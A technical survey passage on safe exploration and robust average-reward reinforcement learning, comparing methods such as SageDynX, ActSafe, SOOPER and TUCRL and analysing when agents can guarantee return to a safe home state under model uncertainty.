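The experiments simulate a pendulum, a drone that follows a heart-shaped path in wind, and a car on an elliptical track. The drone and car experiments compare SageDynX with a planner that never learned and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. They measure the accumulated distance from where an agent with perfect knowledge would have been. Averaged over ten random seeds, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much as the other planners, and neither vehicle violated a constraint. Computing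 one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half of one time step.

For the drone, home contains the states close to a standstill, at any position. Its plans must therefore let it stop, but they need not return it to a particular place. This makes sense for a drone that can hover. For a rover, the same choice of home would count being trapped at the bottom of a crater as safe, because the rover is at a standstill there. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the agent can steer between any two states in home.

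### Resets, reset regions and prior policies

Three other designs use similar model sets but secure the way back differently.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the system resets after each episode, so the agent never has to return on its own. A policy is safe if its expected total cost, for example the number of collisions, stays within a budget. The agent starts with a few policies that it knows to be safe. It adds another if that policy is similar enough to a certified one that has enough budget to spare in the worst plausible model. The theory measures similarity very cautiously. For example, in an episode of 100 steps with costs between 0 and 1, noise of 0.1 and a smoothness constant of 1, if a certified policy has 10 units of its budget to spare, the agent can add only policies whose actions differ from it by about 0.0001 per step.

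ActSafe, by As and colleagues, first explores for a fixed number of episodes, each time choosing the certified policy whose path is most uncertain, and then pursues reward. They prove that it stays safe and finds a near-optimal policy in finitely many episodes. For harder benchmarks with camera images, they combine it with large neural network models and report significantly fewer constraint violations, but do not claim to eliminate them.

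A system may also allow a reset only from certain states, such as those a batch chemical reactor passes through before irreversible reactions set in. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, call these states the reset region. Because the dynamics are random, they repeat each control many times, then estimate the probability that the system is in a safe state and the probability that it ends in the reset region. The agent may try a new control only if the lower confidence limits of both probabilities meet chosen thresholds. It must start with one control already known to be acceptable.

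This measure of safety is weaker than it sounds because it is the lowest probability of being in a safe state at any single moment, not the probability of staying safe throughout. If a different tenth of the runs is unsafe in each of ten periods, the measure is 0.9, even though every run is unsafe at some point. Lew and colleagues criticise such moment-by-moment limits for this reason and bound the probability of any violation over the whole operation.

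The proof also requires a great many runs. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of controls to try grows as 1/η³, where η is the uncertainty at which exploration stops, and the number of repetitions of each control grows as 1/η⁹. Halving η therefore multiplies the total number of runs by about 4,000.

In the simulated test, an object starts at the centre of a 20 by 20 square with a patch of strong random disturbance, and it must end within 2.5 of the centre. The agent chooses only the outward trip, and a fixed controller then steers the object back, so the agent learns which outward trips this controller can reverse rather than how to return.

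The SOOPER algorithm, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026), replaces home with a fallback policy. The designer supplies a cautious prior policy, from a simulator or old data, that keeps the expected cost within the budget in every model the agent considers plausible at the start. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the estimate for an action is 3, the agent may take it. If the estimate is 5, the prior policy takes over. When the agent practises in its learned model, the episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent is credited with a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely do better.

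SOOPER guarantees that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning and that the average shortfall in reward tends to zero. This improves on ActSafe, whose reward may be arbitrarily poor while it explores. But the theorem assumes that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. A prior policy trained to drive slowly, for example, may not meet this condition when the car is in a fast skid.

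| Method | What the designer supplies, besides smoothness bounds | What the agent keeps possible | Resets between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageDynX | a home where the agent can stay | reaching home within H steps | none |
| ActSafe | some safe policies | nothing beyond the current episode | always |
| Reset region | one safe control that ends in the region | ending in the region with a chosen probability | from the region only |
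| SOOPER | a safe prior policy | handing over to it within the budget | always |

SOOPER was also tested on a radio-controlled race car, which it steered 60 times a second towards a goal behind three tyres. It started with a prior policy from a simulator and kept learning on the real track. Over five repetitions, its reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and it satisfied the safety constraint throughout. In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER also stayed within the cost limits, and its reward matched or beat that of every other method that did so.

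### Does the true function lie in the band?

These guarantees all fail if the true function is outside the band, and the band depends on a bound B that nobody measures. Data can show that B is too low but never that it is high enough, because a function may vary sharply between any two measured points. Suppose the boat's band for the current runs from 0.4 to 0.6, while the true speed is 0.8. A 42-metre trip then counts as certain to succeed, but the boat runs out of power 6 metres from the harbour.

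When the right bound is unknown, Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend setting it high, although this slows exploration. They leave estimating the bound during learning to future work. According to Lew and colleagues, though, the theoretical multipliers for Gaussian processes are often too large to use in practice, so experimenters set lower ones. SafeMDP's Mars experiment was an early example.

SageDynX's experiments depart from the theory too. The planner checks each plan against functions sampled from the Gaussian process or a similar model, 50 for the pendulum and 15 for the drone and the car. The theory requires an extra safety margin to account for functions the sample misses. The experiments omit this margin and instead use a number of samples chosen so that the constraints held. If the true function were itself a random draw from the same distribution, then for a fixed plan the vehicle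 would end up further to a given side than all 15 predictions one time in 16. The absence of violations is good evidence for the tuned planner, but it does not show that the band contained the true function.

SOOPER's theorem accounts for model error by adding a penalty to the cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and a band multiplier of only 1, the penalty is about 3,000 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would raise the estimated total cost to about 300, although the true total cannot exceed 100. With this penalty, the agent would keep falling back on its prior policy until its model was almost exact. In the experiments, SOOPER measures uncertainty about the dynamics by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, much as Leave No Trace did for the chance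 of a reset. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes these estimates as reliable in practice, but an ensemble has no proven error band.

Lew and colleagues come closest to testing a wrong band. Their simulated robot floats on a flat surface and must carry a load of unknown mass past obstacles. Its model combines features that a neural network learned beforehand from many similar systems, and the robot adjusts only their weights as it moves. For comparison, the researchers gave it generic features that could not represent the true dynamics well, though the initial uncertainty was calibrated. The method should reach the goal without violating a constraint in at least 90% of runs.

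| Model, in 250 runs each | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Generic features | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Learned features, ignoring uncertainty about the weights | 19.6% | 37.2% |

With the generic features, the robot hit an obstacle in 16% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the learned features at low noise. The wrong band also made the robot set out for the goal too early, after one exploratory trip on average instead of more than two. The comparison varies the features but not B, so it does not show how the failure rate rises as B falls further below the true value.

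Lew and colleagues' own method does not need B. It assumes instead that the learned features can represent the true system and that the initial uncertainty is wide enough. An engineer can check both assumptions on held-out data before the robot sets out, but only for systems like those in the training data. Lew and colleagues trained on total masses between 25 and 60 kilograms, so the check would not cover a robot and load totaling 80 kilograms. They also ran the method in real time on a 16-kilogram robot with weak thrusters.

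### Safe ground that the agent never finds

Even with a correct band, the agent may miss large safe areas. Suppose a strip of water outside the harbour has a current too strong for the boat to turn back against. Beyond it lies a calm lagoon with a one-way channel back to the harbour. The round trip is safe, but a boat that turns round inside the strip is lost. To certify the round trip, the boat would need measurements from the strip, which it cannot get by safe trips. The theorem for the 2025 exploration algorithm excludes such plans, because a pessimistic plan cannot be gradually changed into one of them without passing through an unsafe plan. Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise note that exploration may not get beyond the connected group of acceptable controls around the first one.

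In their experiment, with both thresholds at 90%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 after 1,000 rounds, measured over controls drawn from the whole range. With no thresholds, it was 0.002. The estimate falls towards zero where the agent has no data, so most of the larger error probably comes from safe controls that the agent never tried and still treats as unsafe.

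## 2023 to 2026: when every model in the set allows return

Researchers who study long-run average reward, the reward per step over a run that never ends, often require every model in the set to allow return. They then ask how much a single policy can earn in all of them. Requiring return makes exploration safer. Suppose a boat's crew has never reached the lagoon beyond a strong current and cannot tell whether no route exists or they have not found one yet. They have to leave the question open if a wrong turn might prevent them from returning. When they can come back from anywhere, they can keep looking, and the only danger is that they look for too long.

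### Unreachable or only rarely reached

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) begins with states that are listed in a model but can't be reached. In a standard test problem, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The usual program lists every combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, which gives 500 states, 100 of which can never occur. The optimistic learner UCRL2 assumes the highest possible reward in every state it has not visited, so it keeps searching for a way into those 100. In the experiment, its regret grew in proportion to time.

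TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, guesses instead. After t steps in a world with S states and A actions, it checks whether the agent has tried an action in a given state more than about √(t/(SA)) times. If so, it assumes that the action leads only to states the agent has already visited. In the taxi world, which has six actions, the limit is about 32 tries after three million steps. Because the limit keeps rising, TUCRL eventually reconsiders the actions it rejected, so a wrong guess only delays a discovery.

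ASE needed a known p_min to determine which outcomes are possible, because a wrong guess could have been fatal. TUCRL does not need p_min, but its theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Under that assumption, TUCRL's regret over T steps grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. For example, an agent might have two actions. One earns 1/2 per step. The other earns nothing but leads, with probability ε, to a state where the agent earns 1 per step. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both keep its regret logarithmic when ε is zero and learn within a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε when ε is positive. Logarithmic regret allows only about ln T tries of the second action in T steps. With ε = 0.01, the agent needs about 100 tries to have a good chance of reaching the better state, which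 at that rate would take about e¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10⁴³.

### Weak communication and uniform return

A model is weakly communicating if some group of states can all reach one another and the agent eventually leaves every other state for good under any policy. A model set is weakly communicating if all its models are. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) reports that the first results on worst-case average reward, from 2023, needed a stronger condition. That condition excludes any world in which the agent could choose which of two separate places to settle in.

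Uniform return does not require weak communication, because it allows traps that the agent can avoid, while weak communication allows no traps. In the rover's original model, Slope has almost-sure return, but the model is not weakly communicating because the rover can stay at Camp forever and can never leave Pit.

Weak communication also does not guarantee return to a particular home. Wang and Si point out that the group of connected states may differ from model to model. For example, suppose a raft without an engine is on a river between two villages. The current carries it east in one model and west in the other. Each model is weakly communicating, and its group is the single village downstream. But if the raft's home is the eastern village and the current runs west, the raft cannot get back.

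The implication does hold if, in every model, the agent can stay at home for as long as it likes.

Claim: if the model set is weakly communicating and the agent can always stay at home, every state has uniform return.

To prove this, take any model m in the set. An agent can stay at home and never leave it for good, so home belongs to m's group of connected states. An agent that starts outside that group eventually enters it, and from there a path leads home. A path home therefore exists from every state. An agent that picks its actions at random has a positive chance of following such a path, so in a finite world it gets home with probability one. The random policy does not depend on m, so it works for the whole set.

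It can be very slow, though. Suppose an agent has to enter a code of 20 presses on two buttons to open its front door, and any wrong press resets the lock. The agent can walk out again later, so all states are connected. Pressing at random takes about two million presses on average, but an agent that remembers which presses worked needs at most 230.

### The worst case equals the lowest optimum

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, work out what such learning is worth. They allow any model set, including those that link the transition probabilities of different states, and let nature fix one model for good. Let J(m) be the highest long-run average reward that an agent could earn if it knew that m was true. In a weakly communicating model, J(m) is the same from every starting state. Wang and Si prove that if the whole set is weakly communicating, a single policy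 earns J(m) in every model m. Hence

max over π of [ min over m of (average reward of π in m) ] = min over m of J(m).

(For infinite sets, the minimum may be a limit that no model attains.)

No policy can earn more than J(m) in model m, so none can guarantee more than the lowest J(m). A policy reaches that limit if its expected regret grows more slowly than time in every model. Its regret per step then tends to zero, so its average reward tends to J(m) whichever m is true.

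The remaining step is to show that such a policy exists. Published learning algorithms for weakly communicating models have regret bounds that hold with high probability over a fixed number of steps. Zhang and Xie's 2023 algorithm, for example, keeps regret over L steps to the order of √L ln L, except with probability 1/√L. Regret over L steps can never exceed L, so the exceptional cases add at most √L to the expected regret. Wang and Si run such an algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and discard all data at the start of each block. Because return is possible, J(m) is the same from every state, so an agent that finishes a block in a bad state has suffered no permanent loss.

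This result applies to getting home if the agent earns 1 for each step at home and 0 elsewhere, and can stay at home once there. J(m) is then the best probability of getting home in m. At the fork whose wrong road loops back, every state can reach every other in both models, so J is 1 in both and a learning agent averages 1 per step in the long run. Planning over the rectangular extension guaranteed nothing at the same fork.

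Nilim and El Ghaoui had proved a similar equality by assuming that transition probabilities can be chosen independently for each state and action. Here the equality comes from learning, and it holds even when the probabilities in different states are linked. The learning agent also does not need to find the worst model, which can be NP-hard when such links exist.

### A state that the agent visits only once

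Without weak communication, the equality can fail. Wang and Si's example is in effect the fork whose wrong road ends in a trap, with rewards added. From state i, one action leads to e₁, where the agent earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to e₂, where it earns nothing forever. The two models differ in which action leads to which state.

An agent that knew the model would earn 1, so J is 1 in both models. But, as at the fork, no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. Every policy therefore falls short by an average of at least 1/2 per step in at least one model, so its regret there is linear.

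Wang and Si say the equality fails because the agent visits i only once, whatever it does. Weak communication removes this obstacle, but a sign at i would also restore the equality, even if the trap remained.

### Optimal in the long run, poor until then

A long-run average does not depend on any finite part of the run, so a rover that gets home after a billion steps scores as well as one that gets home after ten.

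Wang and Si show that a policy can be optimal by the long-run average and still keep losing reward long after the start. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The policy takes the zero-reward action in bursts that grow longer but make up a shrinking share of all steps. For instance, it might have taken that action in one step in 20 after 2²⁰ steps (about 52,000 out of a million) and one in 40 after 2⁴⁰ (about 27 billion out of 1.1 trillion). The share tends to zero, so the policy is optimal by the long-run average, but its total loss grows almost linearly with the number of steps. For any slower-than-linear growth rate, some policy that is optimal in this sense has a total loss that grows faster.

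The total loss of ordinary learning algorithms also grows roughly as √T, because they never stop exploring. Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this growth when loss is measured against the guaranteed average. The agent starts by assuming that the true model is m*, the one with the lowest optimum, and follows the best policy for it. Meanwhile, it compares the probability that m* assigns to the observed moves with the average probability that the alternatives assign to them. If the average is at least 1/ρ times the probability under m*, the agent rejects m* and runs a learning algorithm until the end of the block. By Ville's inequality, the probability of rejecting m* when it is true is at most ρ. If m* is false in a way the agent can observe, the expected time to reject it grows only as ln(1/ρ).

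Suppose block j lasts 2ʲ steps and ρ is 4⁻ʲ, one of the permitted choices. A false alarm in block j reduces total reward by at most 2ʲ, so the expected loss from false alarms over the whole run is at most the sum of 2ʲ × 4⁻ʲ, which is 1. In the long run, the agent's expected total reward falls short of the guaranteed average times the number of steps by at most (4/3)D + 1. Here D is the largest difference the starting state can make to total reward when the agent follows this policy in m*.

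This guarantee does not limit the loss relative to J of the true model. If the true model is better than m*, the agent may earn more than the guarantee and still lose √T compared with what it could have earned. The agent also has to be given m*, which must be the only model with the lowest optimum. The policy for m* must either keep visiting every state when m* is true, or keep visiting some states in which every other model behaves differently from m*.

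### How far the models may differ

An engineer with one nominal model, perhaps a simulator, may want a policy that works in every model within some distance of it. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) examines when this set of models, called a ball, is weakly communicating, which depends on how the engineer measures distance.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution q from a nominal distribution p is the sum of q(s′) ln(q(s′)/p(s′)) over all next states s′. It is infinite if q allows an outcome that p excludes, so a Kullback-Leibler ball never adds an outcome. It can remove one, at a price. The cheapest way to remove an outcome of probability x is to scale up all the others by 1/(1 − x), which costs ln(1/(1 − x)). No possible outcome is less probable than p_min. So if the radius is below

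ln(1/(1 − p_min)),

nature cannot afford to remove any outcome, and every model in the ball has the same support as the nominal one. Weak communication depends only on supports, so if the nominal model has it, the whole ball does.

With p_min = 0.05, the limit is about 0.051 when each action in each state has its own ball. If the actions in a state share a budget equal to the radius times the number of actions, the whole budget can go to one action, so the limit must be divided by the number of actions. With four actions, it falls to 0.013.

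The argument also applies to return, because almost-sure return depends only on supports. Below the limit, every state with almost-sure return in the nominal model has uniform return over the ball, even if the nominal model contains traps elsewhere.

Even when return is possible, it may take a long time. In the table, a climb succeeds with probability 0.05 in the nominal model and otherwise leaves the rover where it was.

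| Radius of the ball | Lowest success probability in the ball | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 76 |
| 0.04 | 0.0029 | 345 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 5,100 |
| 0.052 | 0 | the rover never gets up |

For radii up to p_min/8, Lu and colleagues show that no possible outcome loses more than half its nominal probability. Even then, return can take a very long time if it needs several successes in a row. In one of their examples, each state is a rung on a ladder, and the agent moves up one rung with probability p_min and otherwise goes back to the bottom. Even in the nominal model, with five states and p_min = 0.05, the agent needs an average of 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,420 attempts to reach the top. The number of samples in their learning guarantee grows with the square of an average like this one.

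### Two absorbing states

A total-variation ball of radius r contains every model obtained from the nominal one by moving at most r of each action's probability between outcomes, including to outcomes that are impossible in the nominal model. (Total variation distance is half the L1 distance.) Lu and colleagues prove that for such balls of any positive radius, the worst-case average reward is the same from every starting state, even if the nominal model is not weakly communicating. The same holds for Wasserstein balls, which also account for how far the probability moves.

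A little uncertainty does not make every state returnable. Suppose a world has two states, Home and Trap, and the agent stays wherever it is. It earns 1 per step at Home and nothing in Trap, so without uncertainty its average reward is 1 from Home and 0 from Trap. In a total-variation ball of radius 0.01, nature can move the agent from Home to Trap with probability 0.01 at each step and never let it out. An agent that starts at Home then spends 100 steps there on average before staying in Trap forever, so the worst-case average reward is 0 from both states.

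The two values agree because nature can always push the agent into the trap. The agent still cannot return from Trap. Starting at Home still earns 100 more in total reward, but this does not affect the long-run average. Lu and colleagues use almost the same two states to show that 1/r is the best general bound on this difference in total reward. In their version, the agent leaves the trap with probability r in the nominal model, and nature reduces that probability to zero.

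The earlier theorems of Wang and Si show why the result cannot be about return. They give two conditions, each of which makes the worst-case average constant under some technical assumptions. The first is weak communication as defined above, meaning that whichever model nature picks, the agent has policies that take it between the states of the connected group. The second is that whichever policy the agent picks, nature has models that take the agent between the states. This second condition does not give the agent a way to return. Total-variation balls satisfy it because they contain models in which every transition has positive probability.

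The case in which the worst-case average differs between starting states is more informative for judging reversibility. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) provides equations for this case over (s, a)-rectangular sets. In them, the agent and nature both compare long-run averages first, then compare finite differences in total reward only among choices that tie.

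Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at home and nothing elsewhere, and never leaves home once it arrives. The long-run average reward from each state is then the guaranteed probability of return. Comparing the averages gives the same equation as the worst-case recursion. That recursion had to start from zero to find the right solution, whereas Wang and Atia find it with the equation for total reward.

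They also show that the averages can change abruptly. If a state leads to permanent reward 1 with probability ε per step, its average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero. The last row of the climbing table shows the same jump.

### Are these balls confidence sets?

Lu and colleagues' algorithm samples the nominal model through a simulator to estimate the centre of the ball, but the designer chooses the radius. The balls are not confidence sets, because their size stays the same however many samples there are. In the paper's simulations, the error in the estimated worst-case average fell roughly as 1/√n with n samples per action, but more simulator data cannot reduce the difference between the simulator and the world in which the agent will act. The radius represents that difference, so the agent is protected only if the designer made the radius large enough.

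A total-variation ball can serve as a confidence set if its radius comes from data. The L1 sets built from counts are such balls, and their radius never reaches zero. Unless the agent knows some transitions exactly, the worst-case average over such a set is therefore the same from every state at every sample size, so it cannot show which states allow return. The worst-case probability of getting home before entering a trap does depend on the state, and it rises with more data, as it did in the corridor.

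A Kullback-Leibler ball around observed frequencies has the opposite defect. After 1,000 climbs without a fall, a ball of any radius contains no model in which a climb ends in Pit. The rover would certify the climb because of how it measures distance, whether or not the data justify it. The ball can contain the true model only if the agent has seen every possible outcome at least once.

The theorem of Lu and colleagues meets this requirement by applying only when there are at least (16/p_min) ln(2S²A/α) samples of each action in each state, where α is the permitted failure probability. With 20 states, 30 actions and both p_min and α equal to 0.05, that is about 4,200 samples. The algorithm runs without knowing p_min, but checking whether an agent has collected enough samples requires a lower bound on p_min.
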